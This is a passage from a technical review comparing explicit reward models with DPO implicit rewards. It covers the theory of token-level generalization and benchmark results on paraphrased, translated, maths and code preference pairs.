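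The negative factor in the last row matters too, because the correct answer often depends on the prompt. In Im and Li's motivating example, a model with a risk-averse persona should answer "Yes" when asked whether it would say "I prefer to play it safe" and "No" when asked the same about a statement that it enjoys large risks. Training on the first kind of prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer on the second kind to the extent that their representations are similar. The proof therefore requires tight, well-separated clusters and limits how often different concepts can use the same answer tokens.

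With $K$ concepts and $Q$ training examples per cluster, the 2024 version bounds the share of new pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly by

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

The bound approaches zero very slowly as $Q$ grows. Even with one concept, it doesn't drop below 100% until each cluster has more than five billion examples. The simplified bound therefore supports only the direction of the effect, not any realistic accuracy. An appendix contains a tighter bound.

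Im and Li's experiments are more informative about practice. They trained all the parameters of Llama 2 7B with DPO on between 1 and 16 personas from the same Anthropic dataset. The average margin on new statements increased during training, though more slowly with more personas. The answers were the same as in training, so the experiments don't test answers with new wording.

In the Persona experiment by Razin and colleagues, the implicit reward ranked every pair of the original answers correctly on new prompts, but it failed on paraphrased answers even with the training prompts. The new prompts were an easy test, though, because the correct answer was always to agree, so the model could ignore the prompt.

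Both theorems are compatible with the implicit reward's lower accuracy in the prompt-shift test by Lin and colleagues, because that test also changed the wording of the answers. A clean test of the theory would change the prompts but keep the same set of answers.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption of fixed representations leaves out one way for DPO to generalize to new words. In ordinary training, a step that raises "yes" relative to "no" also moves the prompt's representation towards the output row for "yes" and away from the row for "no". If the row for "agree" resembles the row for "yes", this also raises the probability of "agree". The exact 50% in Theorem 2 therefore doesn't apply to a DPO run that trains the whole model.

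Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the representations adds terms to their equations, which are hard to interpret because they depend on the network's architecture. They argue that these terms don't outweigh the effect of exact tokens, because the effect still appeared when they trained every parameter. The Persona experiment supports this for small models and a simple task. Larger models might have output rows that reflect meaning better, which would make the added terms more helpful, but this experiment included no model above 1.5 billion parameters.

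The assumption of one-token answers is further from practice. Ordinary answers contain hundreds of tokens, and most of them, such as "the" and "is", also appear in the training data. A test set with only new answer tokens is therefore very unusual. Even translated answers usually keep some names, numbers and punctuation. For longer answers, the theory relies on the calculation for a single training step, which shows how shared tokens help or hurt but doesn't give an accuracy figure.

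Im and Li faced the same difficulty with longer answers. They split the reward's change into terms for matching tokens, token probabilities and the similarity of the predicted distributions, much like the parts of $\rho$. But they could not prove a guarantee for longer answers and described the dynamics as significantly more complex.

The assumption that both rewards can fit the training set is reasonable for a small, consistent dataset like the 80 Persona prompts. It can fail when labels contradict one another, or when there are many more pairs than dimensions in the representation. Theorem 2 does not apply in those cases, although the output row for an unseen one-token answer would still not change.

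Changing the training algorithm also affects the two halves of the theorem differently. The Persona experiment used Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Adam also leaves an output row unchanged if its gradient is always zero, so the argument about unseen tokens still holds unless the training setup shrinks all the weights, as some do. But an explicit model trained with Adam need not converge to the same max-margin separator, so the theorem's guarantee for that model may not hold exactly.

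The theory predicts that an implicit reward will lose more accuracy than an explicit one when answers are reworded but keep their meaning. It makes no such prediction when the subject changes too, because the representations may be no more useful than the tokens in that case. An implicit reward is sometimes more accurate than an explicit one on a new subject. Dependence on exact tokens doesn't explain this, so Razin and colleagues expect other factors to matter as well.

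## Paraphrases, translations and new domains: when each kind of reward is more accurate

Razin and colleagues also tested the token-level theory on ordinary preference datasets, with full-length answers and without freezing any part of the models. The tests covered reworded answers and new domains.

After training on chat, the explicit reward models were more accurate on familiar, paraphrased and translated answers, while the implicit rewards were more accurate on code and on one of two sets of maths problems. This partly conflicts with Lin and colleagues, who found no difference on average on familiar data and found explicit models more accurate on nearly everything else.

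### Models, training data and test sets

Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from each of six instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B. They used three random seeds per model, which gives 18 matched comparisons on every test set. They did this twice, first with 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and then with 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect maths solutions.

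Both kinds of reward were trained for five passes over the data, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 32 pairs. DPO used β = 0.01. Both fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, so a failure to learn those pairs can't explain differences between them on the test sets.

There were seven test sets of 200 pairs each, and their categories depend on the training data.

| Test set | After chat training | After maths training |
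|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In-distribution | Domain shift |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | Token-level shift | Domain shift |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | In-distribution |
| RewardBench maths | Domain shift | Token-level shift |
| RewardBench code | Domain shift | Domain shift |

The researchers removed every pair with a prompt or answer above 512 tokens, so the results don't cover long answers.

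### Making the paraphrases and translations

The researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase both answers in each UltraFeedback test pair, and asked it to keep the meaning but reuse as few of the original words and phrases as possible. They read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 valid. The other one answered a question whose only correct answer, such as the name of a country, can't be reworded. GPT-5 mini then checked all 400 paraphrases and flagged 9 as possibly invalid.

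For the other two sets, GPT-4.1 translated the answers into French or Spanish but left the prompts in English. The researchers had already removed prompts that mentioned translation, because translating their answers could produce nonsense.

Every reworded pair kept its original label. The paraphrases were checked for whether they kept the same meaning, but not for whether a judge would still prefer the same answer. Some UltraFeedback labels probably reflect clarity or tone. Having one model rewrite both answers could reduce the differences in these qualities, which would make the reworded pairs harder for both kinds of reward to rank correctly.

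### Results after training on chat

The last column shows how many of the 18 comparisons the explicit model won, tied and lost. A difference of 1 point or less is a tie.

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit | Gap | Won–tied–lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | +10.6 | 18–0–0 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | +10.8 | 18–0–0 |
| French | 64.5 | 61.6 | +2.9 | 13–3–2 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | +5.0 | 16–2–0 |
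| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | −22.4 | 4–0–14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | +0.1 | 7–4–7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | −7.6 | 0–5–13 |

The explicit reward models averaged 66.5% accuracy on the three reworded sets, and the implicit rewards averaged 60.2%. But the explicit models were already more than 10 points ahead on the original answers. Razin and colleagues explain the lead on the original answers by treating the in-distribution test as a mild token-level shift, because held-out answers resemble the training answers in content but use different words.

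The paper describes implicit rewards as less robust to token-level shifts. They were less accurate than the explicit models on reworded answers, but rewording lowered their accuracy by only 4.4 points on average, compared with 8.7 for the explicit models.

Part of the reason may be that the implicit rewards started closer to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so they had less room to fall. Measuring how far accuracy is above 50% partly corrects for this. On paraphrases, the explicit models kept 74% of their original advantage over guessing and the implicit rewards kept 54%, as the theory predicts. On translations, the implicit rewards kept more of their advantage, about 78% compared with 61% for the explicit models.

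A simple version of the theory does not easily explain the translation results. A French answer shares far fewer words with the English training data than an English paraphrase does, so the implicit reward should have done worst on translations. The implicit reward may have used features that translation preserves, such as length, numbers and list formatting. The explicit models may also have represented French and Spanish less well than English. Neither explanation has been tested.

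The smaller gaps are also less certain than they appear from the win counts. All 18 comparisons use the same 200 pairs, and an accuracy of 65% on 200 pairs has a standard error of 3.4 points. A different sample could plausibly change the 2.9-point gap on French answers by several points, but is unlikely to remove the 10.8-point gap on paraphrases.

### Maths and code after training on chat

Across the domain shifts, implicit rewards averaged 72.0% accuracy and explicit models 62.1%. The implicit rewards were far ahead on RewardBench maths, moderately ahead on code and level on RewardMATH.

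If the implicit rewards were better at judging mathematics, they should have led on both maths sets, but they led only on RewardBench. The format of the RewardBench pairs may explain this lead, because it could reveal which solution is correct, as Lambert and colleagues warned. For example, if the correct solutions are usually shorter, an implicit reward that falls with length would rank most pairs correctly from length alone. Comparing accuracy on pairs of equal length would test this.

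The code result is harder to attribute to format, because the correct and faulty programs are nearly identical. A probability ratio may have an advantage on pairs that differ by only a few tokens, which could explain both this result and the DPO models' lead on RM-Bench. Razin and colleagues did not test this and leave the cause to future work.

### Results after training on maths

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit | Gap | Won–tied–lost |
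|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 | −0.1 | 3–12–3 |
| RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 51.5 | +47.3 | 18–0–0 |
| UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 47.5 | +1.2 | 7–2–9 |
| Paraphrased | 46.7 | 43.3 | +3.4 | 10–3–5 |
| French | 48.4 | 47.5 | +0.9 | 7–4–7 |
| Spanish | 48.5 | 46.2 | +2.3 | 10–4–4 |
| RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 | −13.6 | 2–0–16 |

Both kinds of reward were almost perfect on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but this may have been an easy test. RewardMATH has no separate test set, so the researchers drew the training and test pairs at random from the same collection. If several pairs concern the same problem, some test pairs may contain a solution that the models were trained on.

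On RewardBench maths, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%, the largest gap in the experiments. This gap is strong evidence that an implicit reward can learn cues that work on one set of solutions and fail on another. It is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because the RewardBench solutions aren't paraphrases of the RewardMATH ones, and the two sets may also differ in format, length and kinds of error.

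The explicit models may not have learned to check mathematics either, despite their score. They did slightly better on RewardBench than on RewardMATH, which could happen if the features they learned also match the format difference in RewardBench. The chat-trained explicit models scored only 51.3% on the same set, so the training data made a large difference.

Of the five domain-shift sets, one is code, where implicit rewards led explicit models by 13.6 points. The other four are versions of the same 200 chat pairs, on which both kinds of reward scored below 50%. Training on maths evidently taught neither of them much about good chat answers, so it matters little which was slightly ahead there. These four sets make up most of the domain-shift averages, which are close at 50.5% for explicit models and 51.7% for implicit rewards.

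### Scoring by the probability of "Yes"

Razin and colleagues repeated both experiments with the generative reward model from their Persona tests, which scores an answer by the probability of "Yes".

| Training data | Test | Explicit | "Yes" probability | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In-distribution | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| | Domain shift | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
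| RewardMATH | In-distribution | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| | Domain shift | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

The "Yes" model did about as well as the explicit model on reworded chat answers and far better than the implicit reward on RewardBench maths after maths training. Like the Persona experiment, this suggests that the implicit reward is weaker because it relies on the answer's own tokens.

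The same comparison suggests that the implicit reward's strengths have the same source. On code, the "Yes" model scored 78.6% after chat training and 64.5% after maths training, compared with 83.0% and 74.0% for the implicit reward. On RewardBench maths after chat training, it scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. So using the output matrix is not enough to produce the implicit reward's lead, though the difference in training loss is a caveat here too.

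### Reward margins and reinforcement learning

Besides accuracy, Razin and colleagues measured the absolute reward margin, the distance between the two scores in a pair. Because the two kinds of reward have different scales, they divided each margin by $s$, the standard deviation of all the scores that a model gave on that test set:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{|r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)|}{s}$$

The explicit models had larger average margins than the implicit rewards on all seven test sets in both experiments. On UltraFeedback pairs after chat training, the explicit models averaged 1.01 and the implicit rewards averaged 0.81. On RewardBench maths after maths training, the averages were 1.67 and 1.04.

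Margins matter in reinforcement learning because a policy learns from differences between the rewards of its own answers. The gradient of its expected reward for a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))\, \nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's answers to that prompt. Answers that score above average become more probable, and answers that score below average become less probable. If all the answers have nearly the same reward, the first factor is close to zero and the policy barely changes, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

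The variance of the rewards measures how spread out they are. For two answers drawn independently from the policy, the average squared margin is twice the variance. For example, if half the answers score 0 and half score 2, the variance is 1. Two random answers then have a squared margin of 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 2. Razin and colleagues cite their earlier proofs that low variance flattens the training objective and slows this kind of learning.

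Larger margins help only if the reward ranks the answers correctly. After chat training, the explicit models ranked barely half of the RewardBench maths pairs correctly, yet their average margin was 1.09, slightly above the implicit rewards' 1.06. A policy trained on such a reward could quickly learn to give worse answers.

Implicit rewards may also have smaller normalized margins partly because their scores vary more from prompt to prompt, which increases $s$. Suppose one prompt's answers score 10 and 11 and another's score 0 and 1. Both margins are 1, but the large difference between the prompts makes the normalized margins small. Reinforcement learning uses only the differences within each prompt, and developers can rescale a reward before training.

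Razin and colleagues measured the margins on fixed test pairs and did not train policies on the two rewards, so the benefit for reinforcement learning is a prediction from theory. Under the DPO equations, the policy that maximizes an implicit reward with the same reference model and β is the original DPO policy. In that setting, larger margins might speed up training but couldn't lead to a better final policy.

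### Where the 2024 and 2025 results disagree

Lin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, so the two studies can be compared directly. The accuracies below are averages over each study's base models.

| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback training pairs | About 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Passes over the data | 1 explicit, 2 DPO | 5 for both |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ explicit, 1 × 10⁻⁶ DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ for both |
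| β | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Base models | Gemma 2B and 7B, Mistral 7B | Six models from 1B to 8B |
| Explicit accuracy on held-out pairs | 80.5 | 75.2 |
| Implicit accuracy on held-out pairs | 78.8 | 64.6 |

In-distribution, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit rewards by 1.7 points in the 2024 study and 10.6 points in the 2025 study. The gap was larger in the later study because the implicit rewards were 14 points less accurate than in the earlier one, while the explicit models were only 5 points less accurate.

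The 2024 and 2025 results also differ on maths and code. After training on UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues' explicit Gemma-2B model was 11 points more accurate than the implicit reward on RewardBench's Reasoning section. In the 2025 experiments, implicit rewards were 15 points more accurate, averaging 78.4% across the two RewardBench sets, compared with 63.4% for explicit models. Most of the change came from the explicit models, whose accuracy was almost 20 points lower than in 2024.

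### Different meanings of "shift"

Some of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the test data. Lin and colleagues mostly tested shifts between chat, questions and summaries, where a good answer is helpful, clear and accurate in broadly the same way. The 2025 experiments mostly tested shifts between chat and tasks that check whether a solution or program is correct. What an explicit reward model learns about good answers may carry over in the first case but not in the second.

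The 2024 prompt-shift test went from Reddit summaries to news summaries. The task stayed the same while the wording changed, so the test is arguably closer to what Razin and colleagues call a token-level shift. The explicit model's lead there would then agree with their theory.

This classification was made after the fact, and it doesn't fit every result. The Gemma-2B explicit model was also more accurate when Lin and colleagues trained on chat from Arena and tested on summaries, which is a change of task. More importantly, the two studies got opposite results on the RewardBench maths and code pairs after both trained on UltraFeedback, and different definitions can't explain that.

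How much the wording differs between training and test answers could matter more than whether the test answers are paraphrases, translations or from a new domain. Neither study reports how much vocabulary its training and test answers share, so this is a conjecture. The translations are evidence against a simple relationship, because they change more words than the paraphrases but produced smaller gaps.

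### Base models, training settings and the amount of data

The choice of base model clearly affects the gap. Using the same UltraFeedback pairs for each model, Lin and colleagues found that the explicit reward led in-distribution by 2.7 and 2.6 points for the two Gemma models, but had no lead for Mistral. That variation is much smaller than the 10.6-point average lead in the 2025 study, where the explicit reward was more accurate in-distribution in all 18 comparisons, with models from three families. Base models alone are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies' results, although no model appears in both.

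Razin and colleagues tested the learning rate and β more directly by retraining the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B with values above and below the defaults. They found the same overall pattern each time, so neither setting is probably the cause, at least for that model. They report no such test for the other five models or for full-length maths answers.

The studies did not vary the number of training pairs, which differs between them by a factor of about 50. According to the token-level theory, an implicit reward should rank answers more accurately with more data, because more of the words in a test answer will have appeared in training. Swamy and colleagues' argument that implicit rewards are harder to learn from few examples implies the same. Im and colleagues' 2026 results are consistent with this prediction, since their DPO models ranked 71% to 81% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly,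 though with length-normalized rewards.

Razin and colleagues describe a 2025 theoretical result by Ruizhe Shi and colleagues, who constructed a case in which explicit rewards need fewer examples than implicit ones. The case depends on unusual reward formulas and an estimation method designed for one particular true reward, so it shows that such a difference is possible but not how large it would be in an ordinary language model.

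The amount of data could also explain the opposite results on maths and code. The table combines Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B results with the 2025 averages over six models.

| Training data | Pairs | Explicit | Implicit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 2025 | 2,000 | 63.4 | 78.4 | −15.0 |
| Arena, 2024 | 22,000 | 62.0 | 73.6 | −11.6 |
| UltraFeedback, 2024 | About 100,000 | 83.0 | 71.7 | +11.2 |
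| HH-RLHF, 2024 | 115,000 | 70.3 | 65.0 | +5.4 |

The implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model after training on the two smaller sets, but less accurate after training on the two larger ones. One possible reason is that an explicit model has to learn its output layer from preference pairs alone, and a few thousand chat pairs may not be enough to learn one that also works on code.

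Four results are too few to establish this, and the datasets differ in content as well as size. The 2024 implicit scores may also come from only part of the benchmark. The in-distribution results don't follow the pattern either, since the implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one on average on held-out Arena pairs, even though Arena is the smallest of the three 2024 training sets. If too little data caused the implicit reward's large deficit in 2025, the effect must either appear only well below 22,000 pairs or depend on the five passes over the data.

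Training the same models on 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs would distinguish between these possibilities. No one has done this yet, so the effect of the amount of data remains a plausible guess.

### A later comparison of released models

*RMGAP*, from May 2026, tests whether a scorer can adapt to what a user wants. It compares two released models with the same backbone, the Tulu 3 8B reward model and its DPO counterpart. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles and four main prompts, each written to suit a different answer. In one item, a lawyer who asks for a definition of armed robbery needs a short, formal answer, while a workshop for teenagers needs a long, casual one.

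Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A scorer that ranked the answers the same way for every prompt would therefore get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the right one of the four answers 25% of the time.

| Model | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | All pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 65.1 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 63.9 | 62.7 | 39.3 |
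| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 56.4 | 56.0 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 31.1 |

The reward model led by 7.3 points overall. The DPO model scored 55.4%, which suggests that its ranking of styles depended only slightly on what the prompt asked for. The other DPO model in the benchmark, Zephyr-7B-beta, scored about the same, at 54.5%.

The benchmark also includes two paraphrases of every prompt and measures how often a model ranks all four answers the same way for all three versions. The Tulu reward model was more consistent than the DPO model here too. Unlike the paraphrase test in the 2025 experiments, this one rewords only the prompt, not the answers.

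These results agree with the finding that explicit reward models are more accurate on chat, but they are less well controlled than either of the two earlier studies, because models that share a backbone may still differ in their preference pairs or in how carefully they were tuned. Explicit reward models don't always lead among released models either. RM-Mistral-7B, a classifier that did well on RewardBench, scored exactly 50.0%, below both DPO models. Its scores may barely depend on the prompt, or something may have gone wrong when the researchers ran it.

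The Reasoning results don't contradict the implicit reward's lead on code. The benchmark's maths and code answers were verified as correct, so the pairs differ in style, not in whether the solution works.

### Scoring the steps of an answer

All of these comparisons score complete answers. In maths and other kinds of reasoning, developers also use process rewards, which score the individual steps of a solution. Both kinds of reward can do this. An explicit model can apply its output layer after each step. An implicit reward is already a sum over tokens, so the score for a step $t$ is the sum for the tokens in that step:

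$$r_t = \beta \sum_{k \in \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Razin and colleagues mention both options but leave step-level scoring to future work. Their results on complete answers don't show which would be more accurate. Sensitivity to exact tokens might help an implicit reward locate a wrong number or sign, as it may help with faulty code, but it could also cause the reward to penalize a correct step for unfamiliar wording.
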